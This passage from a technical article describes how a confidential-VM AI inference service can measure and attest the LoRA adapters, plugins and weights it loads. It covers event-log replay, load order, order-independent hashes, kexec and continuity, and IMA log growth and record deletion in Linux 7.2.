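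Two of these routes involve no file, so IMA would record nothing for them. The request to update from disk can include a `weight_version`, but this is only a label that the caller chooses. The tensor route lets the caller name a custom loader, so anyone who can send the request may be able to choose which code handles the weights.

Network transfers also complicate the reference values. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a design in which the trainer keeps a copy of an engine's part of the model, arranges the new weights in the form the engine needs, and sends them. The engine receives only its own part, so a hash of what arrives won't match the digest of the published model, and the verifier would need a reference value for every part. A service that doesn't train its model while serving it should leave these transfer routes out of the boot image, which is much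 easier than measuring them.

If the loader discovers a load that it can't measure, for example because something has enabled a forbidden route, it can extend the register with a random value and discard the value without logging it. Every later replay of the log will then fail until the VM restarts. This takes the service offline, but it prevents the operator from presenting the incomplete log as valid.

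### Plugins that load other code

The vLLM documentation includes a sample resolver plugin for Amazon's S3 storage service. Suppose the loader has measured this plugin and recorded its digest in the log. When prompts name adapters A and B, the plugin downloads them and vLLM loads them, but the log contains no digest for either adapter.

The verifier can still spot the risk, because the log shows that the service loaded a plugin that can fetch other artifacts. If the verifier has read the plugin's source and found that it sends every download through the loader, the log can be complete. Otherwise, anything could have loaded after the plugin without appearing in the log. The verifier therefore has to check whether every piece of code in the log, not just the original loader, records what it loads.

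The operating system can't easily enforce measurement before use. The Linux kernel's *Executability check* documentation notes that Python scripts on a server can make arbitrary system calls and access arbitrary files. Even if the interpreter has Linux check every script file, a plugin can download text and pass it to Python's `exec` function, which creates no file to check. And since vLLM runs plugins inside its own processes, a plugin could replace the function that calls the loader.

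The safest policy is to put all plugins in the boot image. If a service has to add some later, its loader should accept only reviewed plugins and identify them by digest. A stricter design would run each resolver in a separate process that can return an adapter's address but can't load the adapter. The measured loader would then download it. vLLM would need changes to support this.

Like a plugin, a weights file in Python's pickle format can run code when a program opens it. Many older PyTorch models use this format. A loader should refuse pickle files and accept a format such as safetensors, which contains only data.

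### A record for one LoRA adapter

A digest of the adapter's weights doesn't fully determine how the adapter changes the model. A more useful record, with invented and shortened digests, looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "lora-load-v1",
  "name": "my-adapter",
  "adapter": "sha384:7c1e...04",
  "base_model": "sha384:e2b9...5f",
  "tokenizer": "sha384:30d7...a8",
  "rank": 16,
  "scale": 2.0,
  "target_layers": ["q_proj", "k_proj", "v_proj", "o_proj",
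                    "gate_proj", "up_proj", "down_proj"],
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:05:00Z",
  "loader": "adapter-loader 1.4.2"
}
```

| Field | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| `type` | Prevents someone from presenting a different kind of record as an adapter load |
| `name` | Connects the weights to the name that prompts use |
| `adapter` | Identifies the adapter's weights and configuration file |
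| `base_model` | Identifies the weights that the adapter modifies |
| `tokenizer` | Identifies how the service turns text into the model's input |
| `rank` | Gives the inner dimension of the two thin matrices, for checking their shapes |
| `scale` | Gives the strength with which the engine applies the adapter |
| `target_layers` | Lists the parts of the model that the engine changes |
| `time` | Helps people investigate an incident |
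| `loader` | Tells the verifier which rules produced the record |

The base model needs a digest because vLLM may identify it only by name. vLLM's older format for listing adapters doesn't specify the base model's name, and its newer format takes the name from the operator.

The record should give the scale as the value of $\lambda$ that the engine uses, not just the settings in the adapter's configuration. In the usual LoRA method, $\lambda = \alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a setting. Li and colleagues' adapters have $\alpha = 32$ and $r = 16$, which gives a scale of 2. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses 64 for both, which gives a scale of 1 under the usual rule but 8 under rank-stabilised LoRA, a variant that divides $\alpha$ by the square root of the rank. The record must also show when the scale is zero, which left a valid adapter with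 no effect in Li and colleagues' tests.

Settings outside the adapter's files can also change its effect. vLLM's option `--lora-target-modules` limits adapters to certain parts of a model. Li and colleagues' smallest adapter has 392 matrices over 28 layers, or 14 per layer, one pair for each of the seven parts in the record above. If an operator started the server with `--lora-target-modules o_proj`, the server would use only one pair per layer, or 56 matrices. The adapter's digest would stay the same, so the loader has to record the parts that the engine changes instead of copying the list from the adapter. For mixture-of-experts models, the record also needs the layout that the caller declared, because vLLM doesn't check that layout.

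The time is the least reliable field. The register prevents anyone from altering the recorded time afterwards, but the VM's clock may have been wrong when the loader read it, particularly if the clock was set from the host. The loader's version is also only a claim. It helps the verifier choose the right code for reading the record, but the launch measurement is the evidence of which loader ran.

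The loader should extend the register with a hash of the whole record, not only the adapter's digest. Otherwise, someone could edit the scale in the log and replay would still succeed. The log also has to keep the record's exact bytes, because two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or field order, which would change the hash.

### Digesting a model in many files

A fine-tuned model usually comes as several weights files, with configuration and tokenizer files. Joining the files and hashing the result isn't safe, because the hash doesn't depend on where one file ends and the next begins. Files containing `AB` and `C` would give the same hash as files containing `A` and `BC`.

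The usual solution is a manifest, which is a list of every file with its hash. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, has a signing format that covers weights, configuration files, tokenizers and even datasets with one signature over such a list. In the Sigstore-based version that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, each entry pairs a file's path with its hash. These commands make a simple manifest:

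```
cd /srv/models/my-model
find -L . -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z |
  xargs -0 sha384sum > /run/my-model.manifest
sha384sum /run/my-model.manifest
```

The last line prints one digest for the whole model. Sorting matters because `find` can list the same files in a different order on another machine. The `-L` option follows symbolic links, which Hugging Face's download cache uses in place of ordinary files. Without it, the manifest of a cached model could be empty.

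These commands read the files from disk, so they are suitable for publishing a reference value. In the VM, the loader should build the manifest from the bytes in memory and give the engine only the files in the manifest. If the engine can still read the original directory, an extra Python file there might run without appearing in the manifest. Separate hashes also let the loader process several files at once and report which one is wrong.

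A valid signature doesn't replace the load record, because an operator could download a properly signed model and serve a different one. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that Sigstore signs model files at rest but does not cover inference outputs. The loader should therefore check the signature and then record the manifest's digest.

Some fine-tunes are made by merging an adapter into the base weights, so each changed layer contains $W_0 + \lambda BA$. The merged file has a new digest with no visible connection to the digests of the base or the adapter. Proving the connection requires measuring the merge or the training as it happens.

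### How long the hashing takes

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) measures training and fine-tuning as well as inference. It links the digest of a fine-tuned model to the digests of the original model, the tokenizer, the training settings and the data. A client can then combine this evidence with a later proof that the fine-tuned model produced a particular answer.

The prototype ran in a TDX VM with 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory, on a machine with an Intel Xeon Silver 4514Y processor and an NVIDIA H100 NVL GPU. The GPU was in confidential mode, and the evidence includes the GPU's signed report. Both matter for any loader that sends weights to a GPU, because the weights then leave the VM's protected memory.

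For a single answer, PAL\*M works as follows:

1. A client sends the requested operation, a fresh challenge and a prompt.
2. The VM reads the model into its memory and hashes it.
3. The model answers the prompt.
4. The VM hashes the prompt, the tokenizer and the answer.
5. It puts the operation, the challenge and the digests into the quote's report data.

The report data field has room for only two SHA-256 digests. A service that needs to report more has to hash the values together, put the result in the field and send the values separately.

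Chantasantitam and colleagues averaged five runs for each model. Dividing the size by the measurement time gives the hashing rate:

| Model | Size | Measurement time for one answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 GB | 27.17 s | 0.55 GB/s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 GB | 16.27 s | 0.49 GB/s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 7.15 GB | 14.59 s | 0.49 GB/s |

At about 0.5 GB/s, a 100 MB adapter should take

$$t = \frac{0.1\ \text{GB}}{0.5\ \text{GB/s}} = 0.2\ \text{s}.$$

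This assumes that measurement time is proportional to size, with no large fixed overhead. The processor can exceed that rate. When the prototype evaluated the same Llama model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, measurement took only 10.13 seconds, or about 1.5 GB/s. At that rate, measuring the adapter would take 0.07 seconds.

Measuring the 15 GB model for one answer nearly tripled the total task time, from 14.54 to 43.31 seconds. But a session of 50 prompts needed 28.25 seconds of measurement in total, only about a second more than a single prompt, because the system hashed the model once. Hashing an adapter once when it loads therefore takes little time, but hashing a whole model for every prompt would be impractical.

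PAL\*M also avoids TOCTOU faults with training data that is too large for memory. It hashes each item as the training program reads it, using a method that gives the same result regardless of the items' order.

### Where the digest goes

*Trusted Model Environment* (September 2026) reports that hashing the base model and adapter together at startup took 58.4 to 65.1 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the same type of processor and GPU as PAL\*M. The 8-billion-parameter model took 58.4 seconds. If it uses two bytes per parameter, it is about 16 GB, so the hashing rate was about 0.27 GB/s. At that rate, hashing a 100 MB adapter alone would take about 0.4 seconds.

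The design produces a signed statement containing the model's digest and, for each answer, another that ties the output to the system prompt, the inputs and the model statement. A hardware quote for every statement would be slow, so the VM can create its own signing key, have the hardware attest it once, and use it from then on. In one test, this cut attestation overhead by a factor of about 24.

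Separate digests for the base and the adapter, as in the record above, let the service replace the adapter without hashing the base again. Hashing then takes a fraction of a second instead of about a minute. A single digest for both works well if neither changes.

Imamura proposes a more flexible arrangement for a company that wants to keep its weights secret. The inference server is open source, and the launch measurement and an IMA log identify it. The server hashes the weights it loads and puts the digest in the report data, an RTMR or an IMA log. The verifier can't inspect the weights, but it can trust the digest because it has checked the code that computed the digest. Imamura sketches this server but didn't build it.

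| Design | When it hashes the weights | Where the digest goes | What happens with a later adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | As they load | The loader compares it with an approved value | The design allows one adapter per VM |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Once for each answer or session | Report data | The next proof can include it |
| *Trusted Model Environment* | Once, at startup | A signed statement that later ones refer to | The service has to hash the base and adapter again |
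| Imamura | As they load | Report data, an RTMR or an IMA log | An RTMR or IMA log can add it to the history |

Software fills in the report data afresh for each quote, so it can connect a model to a particular answer, but it doesn't preserve a record of earlier loads. If the hospital received quotes identifying adapter A at 9:00 and 9:10, the service could have used adapter C in between. An RTMR would preserve C's record but wouldn't show which adapter produced a given answer. A service can use both by keeping its load history in RTMR3 and putting a hash of each answer and its adapter's digest in the report data.

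### What a digest leaves unknown

A digest identifies an adapter but doesn't show what it does. A tiny change to one weight and a hidden instruction to leak patient names both produce a new digest, and the verifier can't tell from the digests which change is harmless. Someone has to examine the adapter before adding its digest to the list of reference values.

Identical digests don't guarantee identical answers. Li and colleagues ran the same program, 8-billion-parameter base model and adapter on a CPU and on an NVIDIA H20 GPU, and the outputs matched on 396 of 400 prompts. Small differences in arithmetic can change the output when two possible next tokens have almost equal scores. A client therefore can't treat one unexpected answer as proof that the operator swapped the adapter.

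Imamura suggests attaching test results to a model's digest. A measured auditing program would run in a confidential VM with a GPU, test the secret weights on a benchmark, such as one for resistance to prompt injection, and produce a hardware-signed statement of the weights' digest and score. The verifier would then check that the running service's evidence contains the same digest. The working prototype only scans Python source code for security problems inside Intel SGX, an older technology that protects single programs.

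A company could run many audits and publish only the good results, so Imamura recommends that clients specify the tests they require. The audit would also have to cover the base model and adapter together, as the service uses them, because a good score for the base model doesn't show how it behaves with an adapter attached. A service with 300 customer adapters would need 300 audits, and would have to repeat them all whenever it changed the base model.

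## Load order, reloading and which artifacts are active

When users' requests decide which adapters load and when, nobody can predict the value of RTMR3 in advance. A verifier therefore can't compare it with a single reference value, as it does with the launch measurement, although that would be the easiest check.

### Ten adapters in 3,628,800 orders

In the toy example, loading A and then B left a different value from loading B and then A. Ten adapters that load once each can arrive in

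$$10! = 3{,}628{,}800$$

orders, and with a real hash function each order leaves a different value. At any given moment, some of the ten may not have loaded yet. Counting every order of every subset gives 9,864,101 possible histories, and there is no upper limit if adapters can load more than once.

RTMR3 values also differ between replicas of one service. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo, a system that spreads requests over many inference servers, describes routing requests to the workers that hold the right adapter. Workers will therefore tend to hold different adapters, and two uncompromised workers may never have the same RTMR3 value. If the load records include the time, as in the LoRA example, the values will differ even when workers load the same adapters in the same order.

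The verifier therefore has to check the log entry by entry, as it does for dstack. It needs only ten reference digests for ten approved adapters, whatever order they load in.

### Load A, load B, return to A

Judging entries separately shows whether each adapter is acceptable, but not which one the service is using. Suppose an operator serves adapter A as `my-adapter`, replaces it with adapter B, finds that B gives worse answers, and goes back to A. The table shows what each of three kinds of log would record at each step.

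| Step | Plain load log | Log with activation events | IMA log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load A and serve it | Load A | Load A, activate A | A |
| Load B and serve it | Load B | Load B, activate B | B |
| Return to A, which is still in memory | Nothing | Activate A | Nothing |
| Or return to A by loading its file again | Load A | Load A, activate A | Normally nothing |

If A stayed in memory, the plain log ends with B, and a verifier that treats the last entry as the current adapter wrongly concludes that B is current. If the loader read A again, the log ends with A but still doesn't show whether the service is using A alone or both adapters.

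IMA's log ends with B in both cases, because IMA drops duplicate records unless the kernel was built with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE`. Sugandhi (2021) warned in *IMA*, the patch that added this option, that an attestation service "would incorrectly conclude" that the second value was the latest.

The option is off by default. In Sugandhi's thread *device mapper target measurements using IMA* (2021), a tester who created the same disk device twice got a second record only after turning it on. A service that detaches a model's dm-verity volume and later reattaches it might also get no second record with the option off. Since June 2026, the Linux kernel (2026) has also had a setting, `ima_flush_htable`, that makes IMA discard old digests when an administrator deletes old records. With that setting, IMA may record a return to A if a deletion happened in between, and omit it otherwise.

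A plain load log proves that the service loaded an artifact at some time since the log began, but not that the artifact is still in use.

### Recording activation and unloading

The loader can fill this gap by recording what happens to an adapter after it loads. For the example above, with shortened digests, the log could look like this:

```
1  load      sha384:7c1e...04
2  activate  my-adapter  sha384:7c1e...04
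3  load      sha384:d85a...21
4  activate  my-adapter  sha384:d85a...21
5  activate  my-adapter  sha384:7c1e...04
6  unload    sha384:d85a...21
```

The verifier reads the entries in order and keeps a table of names and digests. After entry 5, `my-adapter` refers to A again. After entry 6, B should no longer be in memory.

The loader should record an activation before activating the adapter, but record an unload only after the engine has removed it. If the loader crashes halfway through either action, the log may then list an adapter that the service isn't using, but it won't omit one in use.

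vLLM's in-place replacement is designed for training runs that swap adapters without interrupting inference. If a switch happens while the model is generating an answer, both versions of the adapter may have contributed to that answer, even if the log shows a clean switch.

An unload event is also weaker evidence than a load event. The loader hashes the bytes it loads, but it usually relies on the engine to report an unload, and a bug or a hostile plugin could leave adapter B in memory after that report. If the verifier treats B as dangerous, it should probably reject the VM once B appears in the log, regardless of later entries. This applies even more to plugins, since a plugin may have changed the server's code before it was unloaded.

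An active adapter does not necessarily affect every answer. If an operator registers one default adapter for audio and another for images, vLLM applies neither to a prompt that contains both audio and images, because it allows only one adapter per prompt. The answer would then come from the base model alone, although the log would correctly show two active adapters.

A client that only needs to know which adapters are active now may not want to process thousands of events. Dynamo's `GET /v1/loras` request lists the loaded adapters, but the reply is unsigned. A measured loader could hash its table of active adapters and include the hash in the report data with the client's nonce. The client would then get a signed statement of the current state, though it would be only as reliable as the loader that keeps the table.

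### Ways to make the history simpler

Sending every load through one process doesn't make the order predictable, but it saves the verifier from having to reconstruct it. If two loaders extended one register and kept separate logs of 20 entries each, the verifier might have to try up to

$$\binom{40}{20} = 137{,}846{,}528{,}820$$

ways of interleaving them. The IMA documentation asks future kernel developers to keep a single log for this reason, even when IMA extends several PCRs.

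Giving each class of artifact its own register is more useful than sharing one. If the plugins load in a fixed order at startup and never change, their register can have a single reference value, even though the adapters' register keeps changing. TDX leaves only RTMR3 for this, but a vTPM has more registers available, particularly with systemd's NvPCRs.

Separate registers each protect the order of their own entries, but not the order of entries across registers. An operator could move a plugin's entry from before an adapter's to after it, and both registers would still replay correctly. Numbering the records helps only if the hash covers the number. In the log format that pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2025) documents, each record has a number, but the digest that goes into the register covers only the record's content. A loader that needs to protect the order across registers should put a counter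 inside the content.

A service that knows its adapters in advance can load them all in a fixed order and then record a closing event. Suppose the closing event in the toy example has the digest 99. The register contains 43 after A and B are loaded, and recording the closing event changes it to 34, because 4399 leaves a remainder of 34. A verifier that sees 43 can't tell whether the service has finished loading, but 34 means that the service loaded A and B and then declared the set complete. Any later extension changes the value, so the verifier can reject everything except 34.

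The *cel* package defines a separator event, `LaunchSeparatorType`, for containers on Google's Container-Optimized OS. The software extends it into PCR 13 or RTMR3. The event's content is empty if the launch succeeded and an error message if it failed, so the two outcomes produce different register values.

Software can still extend the register after the closing event, and an adapter that bypasses the loader leaves the value at 34. The records must also be identical on every machine, so they can't include times or machine identifiers. According to zkSecurity, dstack's configuration file has a setting, `no_instance_id`, that leaves the VM's identifier empty.

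If the set of artifacts is fixed, a static register may be simpler still. In Phala's comparison for dstack's configuration, a client using RTMR3 replays ten events and then checks individual entries, while a client using MRCONFIGID compares one value.

The most drastic remedy is to restart the VM, which clears the registers and memory together and so gives stronger evidence that adapter B is gone than any unload event. But each restart interrupts the service, and an operator can use one to erase evidence, so a verifier that permits restarts has to consider the continuity of evidence across them.

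### A hash that ignores order

Some hash functions give the same result in any order. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, introduced hash functions for multisets, which are collections that ignore order but count repeats. Their multiplicative version is

$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b}$$

where $M$ is the multiset, $b$ is an item in it, $M_b$ is the number of times $b$ occurs, and $h$ turns an item into a number. The multiplication takes place in a finite field. In the simplest case, this means dividing each product by a fixed prime number and keeping the remainder.

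With the prime 97 and the toy digests 41 for A and 17 for B:

| History | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 41 × 17 = 697 | 18 |
| B, then A | 17 × 41 = 697 | 18 |
| A, then B, then A | 18 × 41 = 738 | 59 |
| A, then B, then remove B | 18 × 40 = 720 | 41 |

The last row works because 17 × 40 = 680, which leaves 1 when divided by 97, so multiplying by 40 cancels B and gives the same result as A alone. This allows a system to hash its current state instead of its history. Maitin-Shepard, Tibouchi and Aranha's *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) gives the example of a database whose hash equals the sum of the hashes of all its transactions. For an AI service, each load would multiply the value and each unload would divide it.

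Simpler operations are less suitable. If a service combined digests with XOR (exclusive or), loading A twice would cancel A out. Clarke and colleagues' XOR version avoids this by counting the items. But that version and their version based on ordinary addition both need a secret key, so a public verifier couldn't recompute either hash. The multiplicative version needs no key. Its security depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, so the prime must be far larger than 97.

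PAL\*M, which measures training data as a program reads it, uses this function with a 2,048-bit prime. Chantasantitam and colleagues chose it because training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result for every run. Measuring each record took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, which is slow for operations that do little computation per record on large datasets. Calculating statistics over 74 million records took 577 minutes with the measurement and 332 without it. Training a small model on the same text after preprocessing took only about 6% longer with the measurement. A variant based on elliptic curves nearly halved the measurement time, but its running time depended on the data, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend it only for public datasets.

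An attacker who reorders training data can change how the resulting model behaves, so PAL\*M hashes each record together with its index in the dataset. If the program requests record 3 and the host returns record 7, the program hashes record 7 with index 3, and the final value is wrong. The program can still request the records in any order, provided it reads each one exactly once.

For adapters, the name serves the same purpose as the index. If the loader multiplied in only the digests, an operator could swap the adapters behind two names without changing the result. Hashing each digest with its adapter's name prevents this.

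An AI service probably doesn't need a multiset hash, though, because it can sort the digests of its active adapters and hash the sorted list. *Composable Attestation* (2026) similarly sorts items before building a tree of hashes over them. Three hundred SHA-384 digests total 14,400 bytes, and hashing them at PAL\*M's slower rate of 0.5 GB/s takes about 0.03 milliseconds, far less than a single multiset update. The multiplicative method is worthwhile for millions of records, when keeping and sorting a list takes much more work.

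### Why a register can't hold an order-free hash

Software can only extend an RTMR or PCR, and neither has a command for multiplication. A 2,048-bit result also wouldn't fit in an RTMR, since it takes up 256 bytes and an RTMR holds 48.

*Hardware-based Security for Virtual Trusted Platform Modules* (Alsouri, Feller and colleagues, 2013) proposes a TPM command that replaces a value already included in a PCR. The command would combine the PCRs of many virtual TPMs in one hardware PCR, so that the hardware could expose tampering with any of them. When a virtual PCR changed, the chip would divide its old value out of the hardware PCR and multiply in the new one. But the new factor also includes the hardware PCR's previous value, to prevent resets and preserve the register's history, and this makes the result depend on the order of updates again.

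A fully order-free register would be dangerous. If RTMRs multiplied instead of hashing, an attacker in the toy example could wait until the register contained 18, then supply 40 to get 41, which would erase adapter B. To prevent this, the hardware would have to compute $h(b)$ itself and offer no division command.

The loader therefore has to keep an order-free value in its memory. It can put the value in the report data, as PAL\*M does, after hashing it to fit. It can also extend the value into RTMR3 from time to time as an ordinary event. But an attacker with root access inside the VM could change the value in memory. It is safest to keep the full load history in the register and use the order-free hash only as a summary of the current state.

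### What survives a restart or a new kernel

Linux can replace its kernel without a full restart, using a feature called kexec. This clears some records and leaves others in place.

| Record | After a full restart | After kexec |
|---|---|---|
| RTMRs | Zero | Unchanged |
| PCRs of a vTPM outside the customer's kernel | Reset | Unchanged |
| PCRs of a vTPM that runs as a process in the VM | Reset | Lost with the process, unless it saved them |
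| IMA log | Empty | Restored, if the kernel supports it |
| Application log in `/run` | Empty | Empty |

Kexec (bottom row) is a problem for adapter loaders. RTMR3 still reflects the old loads afterward, but the log of those loads is gone, so every replay fails until the VM restarts. If a loader has to work across kexec, it needs to copy its log to disk first, and the loader under the new kernel has to continue that log.

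IMA restores its log after a kexec and uses marker records to show where the kernel changed. According to the Linux kernel's commit history, each new kernel adds a `boot_aggregate` record, which separates its records from the previous kernel's. A change from April 2025 added two more markers, `kexec_load` when the old kernel prepares the new one and `kexec_execute` when it hands over control. The old kernel reserves space for the log at the first step, and that space may run out if many files are opened before the second. The verifier can detect this from the missing `kexec_execute` record. The log will then no longer match the PCR, and only a full restart can fix the mismatch.

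A verifier should treat a kernel started with kexec as new software, because the launch measurement covers only the kernel that booted first. IMA can record the new kernel and its command line if the policy includes rules for them. Few AI services need kexec, and leaving it out of the boot image avoids the problem.

### What continuity a verifier can demand

Within one boot, a verifier can check that a new log continues the old one. Suppose the hospital's 9:00 quote contained 43, after A and B had loaded. At 10:00 the log lists A, B and A, and the quote contains 73. Appending A's digest, 41, to 43 gives 4341, which leaves a remainder of 73. This matches the 10:00 quote, so the new log continues the one the hospital accepted.

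The operator could evade this check by restarting the VM. After 9:00 they could load adapter C, use it, restart, and then load A, B and A again. The register would pass through 43 and reach 73, with no trace of C. To prevent this, the loader should generate a random number at every boot and record it as the first event, so that a restarted VM has different register values from the beginning. A permanent machine identifier wouldn't help, because it stays the same across restarts.

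The hospital can use this to cover a whole session by getting one quote before its first prompt and another after its last answer, both tied to the same connection key and random number. If the second log continues the first, there was no restart in between, and the second log contains every load the loader recorded during the session.

It is harder to prove that the load record is unbroken across restarts. The loader can save its last register value on an encrypted disk and record it as the second event of the next boot. But the host can cut the power at any time and restore an older copy of the disk, which would hide the most recent loads. To prevent this, the loader would have to send each record to an outside party and wait for a reply before using the adapter. Most clients probably only need to know what was loaded while the machine had their data.

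Live migration, which moves a running VM to another host, should not look like a restart. The registers have to move with the memory, or the log will no longer match them. The random boot number moves too, so the hospital can continue its check even though a different machine now signs the quotes.

The main risk is that two copies keep running. Both would have the same history and the same connection key, so one could load adapter C while the other answered requests for quotes. Restoring an old snapshot is just as bad, because it returns the registers to their values before C was loaded. The random number can't reveal either attack, since every copy contains it. The verifier has to rely on the migration software to stop the old copy before the new one starts and to refuse old snapshots, so it also needs evidence of that software's identity. If the platform can't provide this evidence, the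 verifier should accept only VMs that have migration turned off.

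## Event-log growth and how records are removed

An event log grows with every load, and a new verifier has to replay it from the first record. After some months the log can be slow to send and take up a lot of memory. Before Linux 7.2, the only way to shrink an IMA log was to restart the VM.

### From 50 records to millions

The log from before the operating system starts may have about 50 events. IMA documentation estimates that a reasonable policy adds about 5,000 records at boot, and that the log can grow to 100,000 records over time. A faulty policy that measures constantly changing files, such as those in `/var/log`, can produce several hundred thousand.

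An AI service can pass those figures with adapters alone. An `ima-ng` record with a SHA-256 digest and an 80-character path takes 167 bytes. If a service loads 1,000 distinct adapters an hour, its log grows each day by

$$1{,}000 \times 24 \times 167 = 4{,}008{,}000\ \text{bytes}.$$

That is about 4 MB a day, or 1.5 GB a year, and the log passes 100,000 records in just over four days.

IMA drops duplicate records, so a service with 300 different customer adapters at fixed paths normally adds 300 records, however often it opens them. The log grows faster if a training run saves new weights all day. It also grows faster if a downloader gives every copy of a file a new random path, because each path adds a new record. Naming each file after its digest prevents repeated downloads from adding records.

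A loader that keeps its own log for RTMR3 writes more per load than IMA does. The LoRA record shown earlier takes about 640 bytes with full-length digests, so 1,000 loads an hour produce about 15 MB a day, not counting activation or unload events. But the loader's log is an ordinary file that it can compress or move to disk, whereas IMA keeps its log in kernel memory, which Linux can't swap out.

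IMA records also take more space in the kernel than in the exported log because the kernel stores each record in several separate blocks of memory. The code in Sassu (2026), *Add support for staging measurements with prompt*, uses one block each for the file digest, the path, the record's header, its template hashes (one for each PCR bank), and the links that place it in the log and in a table for finding duplicates. With two PCR banks on a 64-bit machine, these probably total 350 to 500 bytes per record, so a year of loads at the rate above would take 3 to 4 GB.

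A service can send much more log data than it stores. Suppose a verifier requests a new quote every ten minutes and the service sends the whole log each time. After 30 days the log is 120 MB, and the service sends that one verifier about 17 GB a day, of which 4 MB is new. A verifier that saves its position in the log needs only the new records. A hospital connecting for the first time still needs all 120 MB before it can send a prompt.

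### The firmware's log area

The firmware's boot log, which Linux presents as the CCEL file, is read-only, so a loader can't record adapters in it. The firmware reserves an area of memory for the log during boot, and the function that appends events is no longer available once Linux has taken control.

The area would also fill up quickly. If it is 64 KB, it has room for 392 records of 167 bytes, minus the space the firmware's own events already take up. At 1,000 loads an hour, it would be full in less than 24 minutes. However, a fixed area keeps the boot log small, so a service can send it in full with every quote.

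### Deleting IMA records in Linux 7.2

On 8 June 2026, the kernel developers committed code that lets an administrator export IMA records and delete them from kernel memory. Ten days later, Zohar asked Linus Torvalds to include it in Linux 7.2 (pull request *integrity*, 2026). The code is in the third release candidate (Linux kernel stable tree, *kernel/linux.git/security/integrity, branch v7.2-rc3*, 2026), and the final version of Linux 7.2 came out on 16 August (Whittaker, *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released with Cache-Aware Scheduling*, 2026). *IMA Measurements Export and Delete*, in the current Linux kernel documentation, describes the same two methods as the June commits.

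A 7.2 kernel can delete records only if whoever builds it turns on `CONFIG_IMA_STAGING`. Sassu first proposed having the option on by default. Reviewing that version, Zohar (2026), *Add support for staging measurements with prompt*, asked for it to be off by default, because deleted records that nobody has saved are "permanently lost". She also wanted deletion treated as experimental until a trusted service existed to store the records. An operator can check for the feature by looking for files ending in `_staged` in IMA's directory.

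The first method moves the whole log to a staging area, where a program can copy it before confirming the deletion:

```
cd /sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima
S=binary_runtime_measurements_staged
OUT=/var/lib/ima-log/000001.bin

echo A > "$S" &&
cat "$S" > "$OUT" &&
sync "$OUT" &&
echo D > "$S"
```

`A` stages all the records and `D` deletes them. The `&&` operators stop the script if a step fails, so it won't delete records it couldn't save. Meanwhile, IMA keeps measuring files and puts the new records in a fresh list. A second `A` fails until `D` has deleted the first batch.

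The second method deletes records from the beginning of the log in one step. If an agent has read the log and saved the first 600 records, this command removes them:

```
echo 600 > binary_runtime_measurements
```

| | Stage everything, then delete | Delete the first N |
|---|---|---|
| When to save the records | Between staging and deletion | Before the command |
| Records newer than the last quote | They leave the kernel with the rest, and the agent has to keep them for the next quote | They stay in the kernel's log |
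| Confirmation before deletion | Yes | No |
| Can also delete the digests kept for finding duplicates | Yes | No |

Both methods require the Linux privilege `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and write permission, which only the root user and group have. An inference server that runs as an ordinary user therefore can't delete an adapter's record.

Older attestation agents may stop working after a deletion. They read the usual log file as if it started at boot, so replaying it from the register's initial value gives the wrong result once the first records are gone. The operator needs an agent or a separate service that joins the saved records to the remaining ones.

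The second method can also delete unsaved records when two agents share a machine. Suppose the log has 1,500 records and both agents try to delete the first 600. The first agent's command removes records 1 to 600. The second agent's command then removes records 601 to 1,200, which may not have been saved by either agent. IMA allows only one program at a time to open the log files for writing, so an agent should be able to prevent this by opening the log for both reading and writing and keeping it open until it has deleted the records.

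### How much memory deletion frees

By default, IMA frees only the file digest and path of each deleted record. It keeps the template hash so that it can still recognise duplicates. For the 167-byte record above, this probably frees about a third of the memory. A log that keeps growing will therefore still fill the machine's memory, but more slowly.

The duplicate check also gets slower as the log grows. According to the Linux kernel stable tree, IMA sorts its hashes into a fixed 1,024 groups. It may have to search a whole group before it can add one record. With 100,000 records, each group contains about 98 on average. After a year at 1,000 loads an hour, each contains about 8,600.

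Starting the kernel with `ima_flush_htable` makes the first method delete the hashes too, so the same adapter can appear in several saved batches. This seems worthwhile for an AI service, since a few repeated records do little harm. A kernel built with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` has no duplicate check and frees everything with or without `ima_flush_htable`.

### Deletion during a kernel change

Replacing the kernel through kexec could lose records if it happened after they were staged but before the agent had finished copying them. IMA therefore passes the staged records to the new kernel, followed by the current ones. Shortly before the kexec, it stops taking measurements and blocks further staging. If an agent then tries to delete a staged batch, it gets an error, which means the new kernel will have those records and the agent shouldn't save them a second time.

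The new kernel's log lacks the records that the agent deleted earlier, so it starts partway through the history, and a verifier still needs the saved batches to reproduce the PCR's value. IMA's marker records contain a count of all records since the previous kexec, including deleted ones, which helps an agent check whether its saved batches are complete.

### Staging or trimming

Two groups of engineers wanted to free kernel memory but disagreed for about six months over how much the kernel should do. Roberto Sassu of Huawei favoured staging, while Steven Chen and Gregory Lumen of Microsoft favoured trimming, in which the kernel deletes the number of records an agent specifies.

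Chen (2025) posted the first trimming patch, *Trim N entries of IMA event logs*, on 2 December 2025. The patch deleted N records together with their hashes and blocked new measurements until it finished. Chen argued that the pause would be short and that nobody needed to trust the program storing the old records, because the TPM protected their integrity.

Sassu objected early on that the patch gave no way to keep the hashes for finding duplicates and didn't coordinate with programs reading the log. A reader keeps its place by counting records, so if someone deletes the first 600 records during a read, the reader's position refers to a different record. Chen replied by asking whether it was necessary to keep the hashes, given how rarely anyone would trim the log.

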